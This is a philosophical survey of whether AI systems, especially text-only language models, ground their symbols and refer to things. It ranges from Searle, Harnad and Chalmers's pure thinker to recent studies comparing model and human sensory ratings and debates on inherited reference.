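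Memorising the program helps Searle even less against the robot, because the robot has parts, such as a camera, that he cannot memorise. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, accepts Searle's argument against purely computational systems. Such a system is supposed to have its mental states purely because it runs the right program, whatever the hardware, so Searle can run the program himself and check whether he understands. Harnad calls this Searle's periscope, because it offers a rare view into what would otherwise be somebody else's mind. The periscope fails for a system that also depends on processes other than computation, because Searle cannot be the whole system.

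Searle could instead take over the robot's senses, and Dennett proposed a case in which the robot is Searle's own body. Searle replied that the result depends on the details. If the rules told him to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain sign, he would soon guess what the sign meant and so start to learn Chinese. Crane makes a similar point about a man who had memorised the rules and then begun to live among Chinese people. But Searle added that the case could be described so that he had no way to attach meaning to the symbols, even in his own body. For example, visual signals might reach him only as strings of digits. He would then be as ignorant as before, but he would also be like Mr Hyde again, with a second process in his body that passes the salt correctly.

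So the man's ignorance is very little evidence about whether the robot understands, but it doesn't follow that the robot does understand. Searle thinks the robot's behaviour is the only reason to say it understands, and that we would drop the idea once we learned that a man was following rules inside it. He says we would then think of the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on AI, suggests that the same reasoning would count against people, since brains work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Searle would reply that we know from our own case that brains produce understanding. That gives us reason to be confident about brains, but it doesn't show that robots lack what brains have.

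### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad gave the problem of connecting symbols to things its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese would look up one string of characters, find another, look that one up and find a third, without ever reaching a meaning. A codebreaker might eventually succeed, but only by drawing on a language and a world they already know. Someone who had to learn Chinese this way as a first language could never start. Harnad thought that a system containing only symbols was in the same position.

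He proposed to build symbols up from the senses in three stages:

- Iconic representations preserve the pattern that a thing produces on the sense organs. They let a system judge how alike two things look.
- Categorical representations keep only the features that separate one category from others, such as those that distinguish horses from cows.
- Symbolic representations begin as names for these categories, and the system can combine them into descriptions.

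Suppose a system can pick out horses and stripes. If it learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Even before the system has seen a zebra, the word "zebra" is grounded because the words in its definition are grounded. Harnad suggested that neural networks, which learn from examples, could find the features that the categorical stage needs.

Searle's robot has a camera too, but its signals arrive as more symbols for the man to look up. Harnad proposes that the system's use of "horse" depends on the processes that sort horses from cows, and the man would not be doing that sorting. In his 2001 paper, Harnad compares two tests of whether a machine has a mind. The first uses only the letters the machine writes, which he likens to judging an artificial duck only by its quack. The second also requires the machine to do what people can do with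 the things they write about.

Harnad's proposal explains how a symbol could come to refer to horses, but Searle could object that a symbol connected to a horse detector is still only a symbol with a cause. Harnad came to think that a robot with grounded symbols might still lack the feeling of understanding. Even if we set feeling aside, we would need to know what makes something a detector of horses rather than of horse-shaped patterns of light.

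### What would make a connection the right kind?

The simplest condition is reliable covariation, which means that a symbol is about whatever regularly causes it. One of the Gifford Lectures discusses a version of this idea that Fodor was trying to work out. Cats might cause the word "cat" more often than any other kind of object does, which would make the word about cats. But if a robot spent its days sorting photographs of cats, its word "cat" would then be about photographs.

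The condition also makes it hard to explain mistakes. Suppose a robot produces the symbol "dog" when it sees a dog, when it sees a fox in poor light, and when somebody hits it on the head. If the symbol is about whatever causes it, then it means "dog or fox in poor light or blow to the head", and the robot is never wrong. Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984. He later proposed that foxes cause "dog" only because dogs do, while dogs would still cause it if foxes didn't. Because the dependence runs only one way, producing "dog" on seeing a fox counts as a mistake.

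According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fred Dretske started from the information that one state carries about another. He tried to solve the problem by using function to separate the causes that determine a state's content from those that don't. Suppose a robot gets wet several times and learns to close a hatch over its circuits whenever a certain internal state occurs. It learned this because the state usually occurred when it rained, so the state now has the function of indicating rain. If a garden hose triggers the state, the state has failed to perform its function and the robot has made a mistake. Natural selection could give animals' internal states similar functions.

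However, it is often unclear exactly what the job is. A frog that snaps at flies will also snap at small pellets, so its detector's job might be to indicate flies or just small, dark moving things. A function of this kind also needs a history, so an exact copy of the robot built this morning would not have the function yet. And Searle denies that there are any functions in nature apart from the purposes of observers. If he is right, a function can't explain how a thing comes to have thoughts, because the function itself depends on somebody else's thoughts.

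A third condition concerns the symbol's effects. The robot's "rain" symbol might be about rain partly because it makes the robot fetch an umbrella, and umbrellas keep off rain, not patterns of light. Rey's version requires much more. His "modest mind" perceives things, draws conclusions, chooses what to do by comparing its goals with how it represents the world, and translates between Chinese and its own internal code. Rey argues that to explain what such a system does, we would have to describe it just as we describe an ordinary Chinese speaker.

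Some addition like this seems necessary, because a thermostat meets a simple version of all three conditions. A strip of metal in it bends as the room cools, its makers put the strip there to register temperature, and the bending turns on the heating. McCarthy was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs, but Searle thought any theory with that consequence was false. A less drastic conclusion is that a system can have a state that is about temperature without understanding the word "temperature". A thermostat has no inferential competence, whereas Rey's system could work out that a cold night might freeze the pipes.

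None of the three conditions supports Fodor's claim that the man spoils the connection. If he follows the rules faithfully, rain still regularly produces the symbol for rain, the symbol keeps whatever function it acquired, and the robot fetches its umbrella. He may make mistakes, but so would a faulty chip. Someone who accepts one of these conditions should therefore say that the robot's symbols are about the world even with the man inside, and that he doesn't know what they are about.

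## A thinker with no senses

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) considers a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything, which Chalmers calls a pure thinker. It has no sight, hearing, touch, sense of its own body or mental imagery, and it cannot send or receive messages. It may be able to notice its own thoughts, since Chalmers does not count introspection as a sense. If such a being is possible, at least some thinking needs no connection to an outside world.

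Philosophers have long disagreed about whether thought requires senses. Aristotle wrote that "the soul never thinks without an image", and David Hume traced all our simple ideas to sense impressions. Plato and Descartes held that the intellect could work without the senses. The argument was mostly about human beings, though. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas thought that people need senses to think, but that angels do not.

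### The floating man

In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna described something close to a pure thinker. He imagined a man who comes into existence all at once, fully grown, floating in still air with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching one another. Avicenna said this man would be sure that he existed but would not affirm that he had limbs or that anything existed outside him.

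On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Matthew of Aquasparta later used the story to argue that self-consciousness doesn't require knowledge from the senses, which is closer to this report's question.

But the floating man still has his senses. He could see if somebody removed the covering, and he could feel his hands if he brought them together. He may also feel his heartbeat or the position of his arms. So the story suggests at most that a man could think without using his senses. It leaves open whether he could think if he had never had senses.

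Chalmers knows of nobody who has lacked every sense from birth. Even Helen Keller, the deafblind American writer, could touch, smell and taste, and she was not born deaf or blind. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a person born without any senses would never learn to think, so a pure thinker would probably have to be something other than a human, such as an angel or a computer.

### The argument that a pure thinker is possible

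Chalmers starts with a being that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. We can conceive of such a being without any obvious contradiction.
2. If we can conceive of something in this way, it is possible unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise.
3. There is no good reason to think otherwise in this case.
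4. So a pure thinker is possible.

We can sometimes conceive of impossible things because we don't know enough about them. Somebody in 1750 could have conceived of water without hydrogen. Thinking might have a hidden nature too. If all human thinking turned out to rely on a process that needs senses, scientists might conclude that anything without this process only appears to think. Chalmers calls this apparent thinking "schminking". He doubts that the word "thinking" works like "water", because Martians could think even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He adds that an AI system that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks.

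Externalism would also give a reason to reject the argument, but only in its strong form. Write *E*(*t*) for the claim that the content of a thought *t* depends on the thinker's links to its surroundings. Then:

- Weak externalism: *E*(*t*) holds for some thoughts.
- Strong externalism: *E*(*t*) holds for every possible thought.

Weak externalism implies that a pure thinker can't have certain thoughts, such as the one Oscar expresses with "Water is wet", but it leaves open that a pure thinker could think that two plus two is four.

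Burge's cases don't fill this gap. Chalmers accepts that somebody who was unsure how to use "two" could defer to their neighbours about it. But even if every concept can depend on other people in some thinkers, it doesn't follow that it must do so in all of them, because a being that works out its sums for itself has no need to defer to anyone.

Chalmers finds the same gap in arguments that thinking involves tools, the body or movement. In 1998, he and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that a person's mind can extend into the tools they use. Clark and Chalmers compared what a tool does with what goes on inside the head, so their argument depends on some thinking happening entirely inside the head.

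### Why "two" has no twin

A Twin Earth story needs two different things that play the same part in the twins' lives, as H₂O and XYZ do. A similar story about "two" would need a number other than two that came after one and before three, was the sum of one and one, and divided every even number. It is hard to see how such a number could differ from two.

The word "and" is similar. Suppose somebody infers "It is cold and it is raining" from "It is cold" and "It is raining", and infers each of these from the longer sentence. That person means *and* by the word, regardless of what liquid is in the local lakes.

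"Cause" is a less certain case. If a cause is whatever makes a difference to what happens, anything that did this on another planet would be a cause there too. But someone who thinks causation is a particular physical process, such as a transfer of energy, could try to imagine a planet where a different process plays the same role. Chalmers thinks it is hard even to set up such a case. If it could be done, a pure thinker would lose its thoughts about causes but could still do arithmetic.

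### What it could and couldn't think

A pure thinker could think about more than numbers. It could think that it exists, and it could use general concepts such as those of an object, a property, a law and truth. With these it could form hypotheses about a world outside itself. Chalmers (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Think?*, the slides for the lecture on which his article is based, gives examples that amount to the following:

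- There is an *x* such that *x* thinks and *x* is not me.
- There is a *y* such that *y* causes this thought.
- There are quantities *q*, *r* and *s* that stand in certain lawful relations.

If the thinker can notice its own thoughts, it could also look for patterns in them and develop a small science of what produces them. Otherwise it could do little more than speculate about the world.

These hypotheses concern structure, or how things relate to one another, rather than what they are like. Chalmers compares the thinker's grasp of colour to that of Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. The thinker might have a mathematical theory of how colours relate but would not know what red looks like. It could also have a mathematical conception of space, though perhaps not the conception people get from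 perceiving space.

The table shows how well the thinker could grasp various concepts, and what changes once it can exchange messages with people.

| Concept | Without language | Reason | With language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, and, exists | Fully | They seem to depend only on how the thinker reasons | Fully |
| I | Fully | Thinking about oneself needs no outside object | Fully |
| Red | Partly | The thinker has never had an experience of red | Partly |
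| Walking | Partly | It has never moved a body or felt one move | Partly |
| Barack Obama | Only as whoever fits a description | It has no causal link to Obama | Through other speakers |
| Water | Only as whatever fits a description | It has no causal link to water | Through other speakers |

### Adding language

Chalmers next gives the thinker the ability to understand and produce language. Words reach it directly in digital form, so it doesn't have to see or hear them. If it reads that Obama was president of the United States from 2009 and that Obama is from Hawaii, it can begin to think about Obama. It has joined the kind of chain Kripke described, which leads back to Obama himself.

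The same goes for water, so a Twin Earth story now works where it didn't before. Two of these thinkers could be exactly alike inside, while one exchanges messages with people on Earth and the other with people on Twin Earth. Chalmers says the first would refer to H₂O and the second to XYZ.

Conversation also lets the thinker refer to things that someone else is looking at. If a speaker says "That person is hungry", the thinker can reply "Then that person should eat" and mean the same person. It can also learn facts from what people tell it, if it has reason to trust them.

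Language doesn't supply the experience of red, though. The thinker could use the word "red" sensibly and defer to people who can see, as Putnam deferred to others about elms, but Chalmers thinks its understanding would remain partial. Putnam's brains in a vat, by contrast, have our experiences of red but no link to water. So a system may lack the inner experience it needs to fully understand "red", or the link to the outside world it needs to refer to water, and conversation can help only with the link.

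### Opponents of the pure thinker

Strong externalism rules out the original pure thinker, the one without language, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose a mathematician loses every sense but keeps proving theorems, and an exact copy of the mathematician comes into existence with no past. Both go through the same steps of a proof about prime numbers. If a thinker needs past links to the world, the mathematician is thinking about prime numbers while the copy is thinking about nothing. Chalmers mentions a case of this kind from the philosopher Peter Unger, and notes that some strong externalists may accept that conclusion.

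Strong externalists could argue that no internal pattern can determine its own meaning. An AND gate, one of the basic parts of a computer, puts out a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if it stands for "false". Unlike a computer, a pure thinker has no users to decide which reading is right.

A defender of the pure thinker could reply that the thinker accepts some sentences and rejects others. Swapping "true" and "false" would turn everything it accepts into something it rejects, so only one reading fits. This reply works only if something inside the thinker makes accepting different from rejecting, and a strong externalist may doubt that anything could.

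But it isn't clear that outside links would do better. The number two doesn't cause anything, so a strong externalist has to say what our own thoughts about it are linked to. If they are linked to pairs of objects, a pure thinker that can notice two of its own thoughts also has a pair for its thoughts to be linked to.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz object for a different reason. They argue that all human concepts, even mathematical ones, have a basis in perception. They reject the older view, summarised in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, that concepts are like words in an inner language that isn't tied to any sense. According to Chalmers, most researchers now think that people use both kinds of concept, and the evidence about mathematics strongly favours the kind that isn't tied to a sense. Even if Barsalou and Prinz were right about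 people, other thinkers might work differently. Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts with no basis in perception.

### How much sensory structure does text contain?

A thinker that receives only text could learn a lot about the senses if people's writing preserves how sensations relate to one another. In Chalmers's example of the New York subway, a reader with enough written answers such as "three stops downtown" could work out a map without ever seeing a train. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes early evidence, from studies in 2021 and 2022, that language models do something similar. The models represented colour words in a pattern that matched how people perceive the colours, and they could reason about left and right.

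Newer studies cover more of the senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 features that people had already rated. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. For each model and feature, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The models showed no sign of falling short in:

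- 16 of 28 comparisons for features not tied to a sense or movement, such as pleasantness and size
- 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses
- 2 of 20 comparisons for movement

All six successes on the senses and movement were GPT-4's, so neither text-trained model reached the human level on any sense or on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may rarely describe movements in writing, or that understanding movement may depend more on having a body.

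In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) had models rate 3,611 words by how strongly people experience what each word names through each of six senses. The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings and people's ratings for four of the senses. A correlation of 1 means the model and people ranked the words identically, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. The last column compares groups of ten people with one another.

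| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

None of these models could smell anything, yet GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed with people about smell as closely as people agreed with one another. GPT-4o can process sound and video as well as images, but it did worse than GPT-4 overall. On touch, agreement with people rose from none in GPT-3.5 to nearly the human level in GPT-4. GPT-4 had learned from images, but it was also much larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of images from the effect of size. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may agree with people more closely.

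A model may know that the word "coffee" is associated with smell without being able to predict how a substance smells. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations on 1,010 questions, such as which of two substances has the stronger smell. The best configuration answered 64.4% correctly. Models scored about seven percentage points higher on average when the question named the substance than when it gave the molecule's structure in chemical notation. This suggests that they rely mainly on what people have written about named substances.

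Text can specify colours exactly, because web pages contain short codes for the colours a screen should display. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly people and GPT-4 associated 70 concepts, from bananas to justice, with each of 71 colours. When GPT-4 received only the colour codes, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.71 on average. The correlation rose to 0.80 when a version that accepts images received both the codes and patches of the colours. The ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.93.

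Mukherjee and colleagues treat the version of GPT-4 that received only codes as a pure language model, although Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as trained on images. OpenAI has published too little about GPT-4's training for a clean comparison. A fairer test used two small Qwen-3 models of the same size. The correlation with people was just under 0.4 for the text-only model and 0.50 for the one that could also process images.

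That difference may come from seeing the colour during the test rather than from a better grasp of the words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) separates these explanations by comparing matched models, trained with and without images, on a shape-counting task presented as either a picture or a written description. The image-trained models did much better when they saw the picture, but with only the description, both kinds did about equally badly. A further kind of training carried some of the benefit over to text.

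*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) likewise found that image-trained models did no better than text-only counterparts on a test of sensory contrasts between words. Xu and colleagues did find that image-trained models improved most on features connected with sight, but the models they compared differed in many other ways.

### What a matching pattern is evidence of

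*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if a text-trained model and one with senses represent concepts in the same way, there is little reason to think the senses help explain how people use those concepts. A close match is also good evidence of inferential competence, since a model that places orange between red and yellow can draw many correct conclusions about colours.

But a model can acquire the pattern without any sensing. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses and to movement. The correlation between its arrangement of words and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. The training consisted of words and numbers, so the model gained no new way to see, touch or move anything. A high correlation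 therefore doesn't show that a system has had the experiences it rates, or that it could pick out a red object if someone gave it a camera.

People born blind provide a human comparison. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, report that many of them associate colours with adjectives much as sighted people do, for example linking red with "hot". *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* cites brain studies that found colour knowledge derived from language in both blind and sighted people, and colour knowledge derived from vision only in the sighted. Someone born blind can understand a great deal about red, although a sighted person knows something more. But blind people have other senses, so they are much better connected to the world than a thinker that receives only text.

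A poor match doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. People born without a sense of smell might give unusual ratings for "coffee", but few of us would say they didn't understand the word.

These comparisons assume that text and sensory input are different things. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that the boundary blurs if language already contains rich sensory information. Chalmers gives the extreme example of an image file, which is a long string of numbers that someone could write out as text. A powerful text-only model might process those numbers much as an image-trained model processes the file. It would then be odd to say that only the image-trained model could sense anything. Chalmers leaves the puzzle open but leans towards saying that the text-only model might be sensing too. If so, a thinker that receives only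 text could still have a sense of sight.

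## A language model trained only on text

A language model trained only on text is the nearest real thing to Chalmers's imaginary thinker with language but no senses. Many current models also learn from images, but the text-only model is the simplest case for asking whether words learned entirely from other words can be about anything. Philosophers discussed this kind of machine long before anyone could build one that worked well.

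### Putnam's typewriter machine

In the 1981 chapter about brains in a vat, Putnam also described a machine that converses by typewriter. He took the idea from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. Turing wanted to know whether a machine could think, while Putnam asked whether a machine that did well at the game would be referring to anything if it had no cameras or limbs and could only answer sentences with more sentences.

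Putnam imagined a machine that could talk beautifully about the New England countryside but could not recognise an apple tree in front of it. People follow what Putnam called language entry rules, which take them from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and language exit rules, which take them from saying "I'm going to buy some apples" to buying some. The machine has neither kind of rule. Putnam concluded that its remarks no more refer to apples than a Churchill-like line traced in the sand by an ant refers to Churchill.

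Putnam admitted that the comparison was not exact. The ant would have left the same line if Churchill had never existed, but the programmers would presumably have written a different program in a world without apples. The machine is causally linked to apples through its programmers, who had seen them. Putnam thought this link was too weak for reference, mainly because the machine is insensitive to whether apples continue to exist. If all apples vanished, it would talk about them exactly as before, and two of these machines could go on talking to each other even if the rest of the world disappeared.

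This test seems too strict if we apply it to people. A sailor in the middle of the ocean would also go on talking about apples after they vanished, and would still be referring to them. Putnam could reply that the sailor would find out on reaching port. But we can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, who died in 1932, even though we will never meet him. We are sensitive to facts about Peano only through records and other people's reports, and typed messages can carry those. A language model trained a year after apples vanished would write about them very differently, because its training text would include what people had written about the disappearance.

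### The octopus on the cable

The best-known modern version of the worry comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) by Bender and Koller (2020). Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is so good at finding statistical patterns that it learns to predict one islander's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful advice.

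In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a form (a string of symbols) and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They conclude that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

The bear example is no longer convincing. The octopus fails because the islanders had never discussed such an emergency, but language models learn from text that contains plenty about bears and weapons, and current models can give sensible advice about both. The islanders' coconuts are a better example. Even if the octopus used the word "coconut" perfectly, it could not pick out a coconut from a pile of other things. In Marconi's terms, it would lack referential competence. But Putnam couldn't pick out an elm, and his word "elm" still referred to elms. So the octopus's inability to recognize a coconut does not settle whether its word refers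 to anything.

### Words that arrive with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, base their reply on this difference between skill and reference. They imagine ants at a picnic forming a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a text message with the same words arriving from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Gödel proved the theorem, so Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's sentences are more like Luke's message or the ants' pattern.

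The argument has four steps:

1. Luke has read one short article about Peano, which contained only that false sentence. He could not tell Peano from Gödel, yet his word "Peano" refers to Peano.
2. So the word's reference does not come from Luke's knowledge, experience or skill. It comes from the word's history, which leads back through other speakers to Peano.
3. The text that a model learns from also has this history, because people wrote it and used "Peano" to refer to Peano.
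4. So if training connects the model to that history in the right way, the model's word "Peano" refers to Peano too.

If the argument works, it answers the objection that a model has access only to form. Luke has little more than form to go on when he uses the name "Peano", and the name's history determines whom it refers to whether or not he knows that history.

Mandelkern and Linzen think the evidence leans towards training making the right kind of connection, because models take part in conversation in fairly ordinary ways, but they do not claim to have proved it. They also describe Izzy, a man who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that when Izzy writes about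 Peano, he refers to Peano.

Izzy shows that a speaker can be extremely isolated and still refer to things. But he has a human brain, so readers probably assume that he has thoughts and wants to communicate them. Critics of language models deny that the models have thoughts or want to communicate them.

If a text-trained model produces the sentence "Peano was born in Italy", Mandelkern and Linzen would say that it has probably produced a true sentence about Peano. Bender and Koller would say that the model has learned only which words go together, and that the reader supplies the meaning.

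### Training in place of an intention

Kripke held that a person who borrows a name must intend to keep its reference. If models have no intentions, this condition looks like a serious obstacle to their words referring. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states of any kind and argues that their words refer anyway.

According to Koch, the purpose of the intention is to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, which rules out cases such as the aardvark called Napoleon. Once people have learned a name, they usually say it automatically, without any intention about its reference. They go on referring to the same person as long as they don't decide to use the name differently. A model with no intentions can't make such a decision, so it meets this condition.

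When a speaker first picks up a name, something has to make it refer to what it referred to for earlier speakers. In people, this is plausibly the intention Kripke described, to use the name with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Koch argues that training plays this role for a language model, because it adjusts the model until it uses words as the training text does. Engineers could deliberately build a system that departs from human usage, but they have not built language models that way.

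Koch extends the argument from names to words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "tiger", because Kripke thought speakers pass these on in the same way. He then extends it to paradigm terms, including words for social kinds such as "money" and "point guard", which apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain real examples. "Peano" and "Italy" are names, so the argument covers them directly. Being born is a kind of event with many clear examples, so "born" might count as a paradigm term, but "in" would need some other account.

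Koch's claim is about what the model's words refer to. He leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything, as a speaker does when trying to talk about somebody.

### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history does not determine what the word refers to. To explain why a word refers to one thing rather than another, we have to find a relevant difference between the two things. History provides one in the Twin Earth case, since people on Earth had always dealt with H₂O and never with XYZ. But history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Whenever people dealt with water they also dealt with oxygen, so every causal chain that leads back to water also leads back to oxygen.

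One could add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply "water" to pure samples of H₂O but not to pure samples of oxygen. Ostertag replies that chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, which is not pure. Even at work, they use the word more strictly in some experiments than in others. We would need to know which of their uses the rest of us defer to, and that is hard to say without mentioning speakers' beliefs and intentions, which the appeal to history was supposed to make unnecessary.

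The same problem arises with "Peano was born in Italy". Peano was born near Cuneo in 1858, and the Kingdom of Italy was founded in 1861. The sentence is therefore true if "Italy" refers to the land and false if it refers to the kingdom. People have long used the word for both, so the history of its use traces back to both.

The best answer is that this problem arises for human words as much as for a model's. Early speakers of English somehow named water without naming oxygen, perhaps because they meant to name a liquid they could drink. Luke didn't have to do that again when he learned the word, and perhaps a model doesn't have to either. This answer implies that causal history alone is not enough, because it counts the intentions of earlier speakers as part of that history.

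However, Ostertag points out that Kripke's condition applies to each new speaker too. He accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had the intentions this condition requires, or if borrowing a word didn't require deference, but he doubts that either is the case. The objection about oxygen therefore depends on whether Koch is right that training can replace an intention.

### Can a model intend to borrow a word?

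The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that it cannot. They agree that speakers don't consciously form an intention every time they use a name. The intention can be implicit, which means roughly that the right concept explains why the speaker uses the word. In their version of the Peano story, a woman called Lucy learns the name from a webpage and acquires a concept of Peano, which later causes her to say "Peano". If she gave the same name to a pet aardvark, a second concept would have to explain her new use of it.

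Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model has nothing comparable:

- The text reaches the model in chunks called tokens, which often don't match words or other units of meaning.
- The token for "bat" receives the same code whether the text is about animals or cricket.
- The same sort of network can learn from protein data or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers indicates that they stand for language.
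- Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about tokens and not about bats or people.

The argument about "bat" is weaker than it looks because the model only starts from the shared code. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research that found that in BERT, an early language model, the internal representations of an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. A model that distinguishes animal bats from cricket bats in this way has something that functions partly as two concepts. The argument about tokens is also weaker than it looks, since people read words as letters, and most letters mean nothing by themselves.

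Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a cluster of numbers is not a concept of a bat, but they would then need to say what more a concept requires. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have the lightweight intention to speak as others do, but warn against asking more of a model than we ask of a child.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a further argument that resembles Putnam's case of the vanished apples. They imagine a community whose writing has the same grammar and statistical patterns as ours, but whose words mean very different things. A model trained on that community's text would plausibly end up with the same internal settings as one trained on ours and produce the same outputs. They direct the argument against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who think that a model's outputs have a derived meaning, much as a photocopy does, because the model is causally sensitive to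 whether text is intelligible.

If this argument counted against inherited reference, though, it would count equally against reference in Oscar and Twin Oscar. An externalist would expect the two models to differ only in what their words refer to, as they do. If people in the other community used "Peano" as the name of a river, their model's word "Peano" would refer to that river.

Names shared by many people raise another problem. Some externalists hold that a model's word refers to the main causal source of the information associated with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if a famous boxer is the main source for the name "Muhammad", a model that tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. Koch handles such cases better because he allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from the message it is answering. The causal chain linking the name to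 its bearer would then run through the customer's question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's text means nothing, so they have to explain how we can learn from it. They say that we treat it as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it what they call an ersatz meaning. Someone who reads "Peano was born in Italy" in a model's answer can therefore learn where Peano was born.

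### Being about Peano without referring to him

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy worry that we give up truth too easily if we say that a model's sentences have only the meaning each reader gives them. Suppose a model's biography of Peano includes the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna". We want to be able to call this false, because he taught in Turin. On that view, people would have to argue about their interpretations before they could check the facts.

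Baggio and Murphy think externalism fits only a small part of language, mainly names and words for natural kinds. It is hard to say what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to. The word "here" normally refers to where the speaker is, but it is unclear where a language model is.

Baggio and Murphy's more basic objection comes from internalism. They hold that people refer to things and that words by themselves do not. A word is more like an instruction to the mind of someone who understands it. On this view, Luke's message and the ants' pattern give a reader the same kind of marks, and the only difference is inside the reader, who suspects that Luke was trying to say something. They think that language models lack the mental systems these instructions are for, and therefore that neither the models nor their words refer to anything.

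They suggest that a model's text can be about Peano without referring to him, in the sense that it has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it. "Peano was born in Italy" would then be about Peano, and we could check whether it was true.

An externalist can ask what makes the text about Peano rather than Gödel. It can't be the information in the reader's head, because everything Luke "knows" about Peano is really true of Gödel, and a sentence about Peano would still be about Peano if every reader were like Luke. If the answer is that English speakers have long used the name for Peano, then what a text is about depends on history, much as reference does. The objection about scope is harder to answer, because an argument that works for "Peano" may not work for "democracy" and clearly needs changes before it applies to "here".

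Baggio and Murphy also ask whether it would matter philosophically if somebody trained a fluent model on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. They think the answer is obvious. But if the trails matched an ordinary model's entire training text, and training ran in exactly the same way, the two models would be identical. An externalist could still say that only the model trained on human writing produces words that refer, because nobody had ever used the ants' patterns to refer to anything. This would be a version of Twin Earth with real machines, except that one model's words would refer to nothing instead of referring to something different.

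### Reference from the designers

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay published by nonsite.org, agrees that an accidental duplicate of a language model would not produce true sentences, but it rejects Koch's explanation of why real models do. According to the essay, online posts serve in training only as data about which words tend to follow which others, not as sentences that refer to things. The essay compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, which someone could do without caring what Kant meant. It concludes that no chain of communication passes through training.

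The model's sentences are true or false because its designers built it to produce true and relevant answers. A thermostat can display a true temperature reading for the same reason, although it has no intentions. The essay also describes a bank's automatic emails addressed to "Samuel". The name refers to a particular customer, even though nobody at the bank was thinking of him, because the bank set up the system to email its customers.

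Putnam dismissed the link to the world through a machine's designers, but he was discussing what the designers had seen. The essay relies on what the designers made the machine to do, which gives it a natural account of mistakes. If the model produces "Peano was born in France", it has failed at its task, like a thermostat that shows the wrong temperature.

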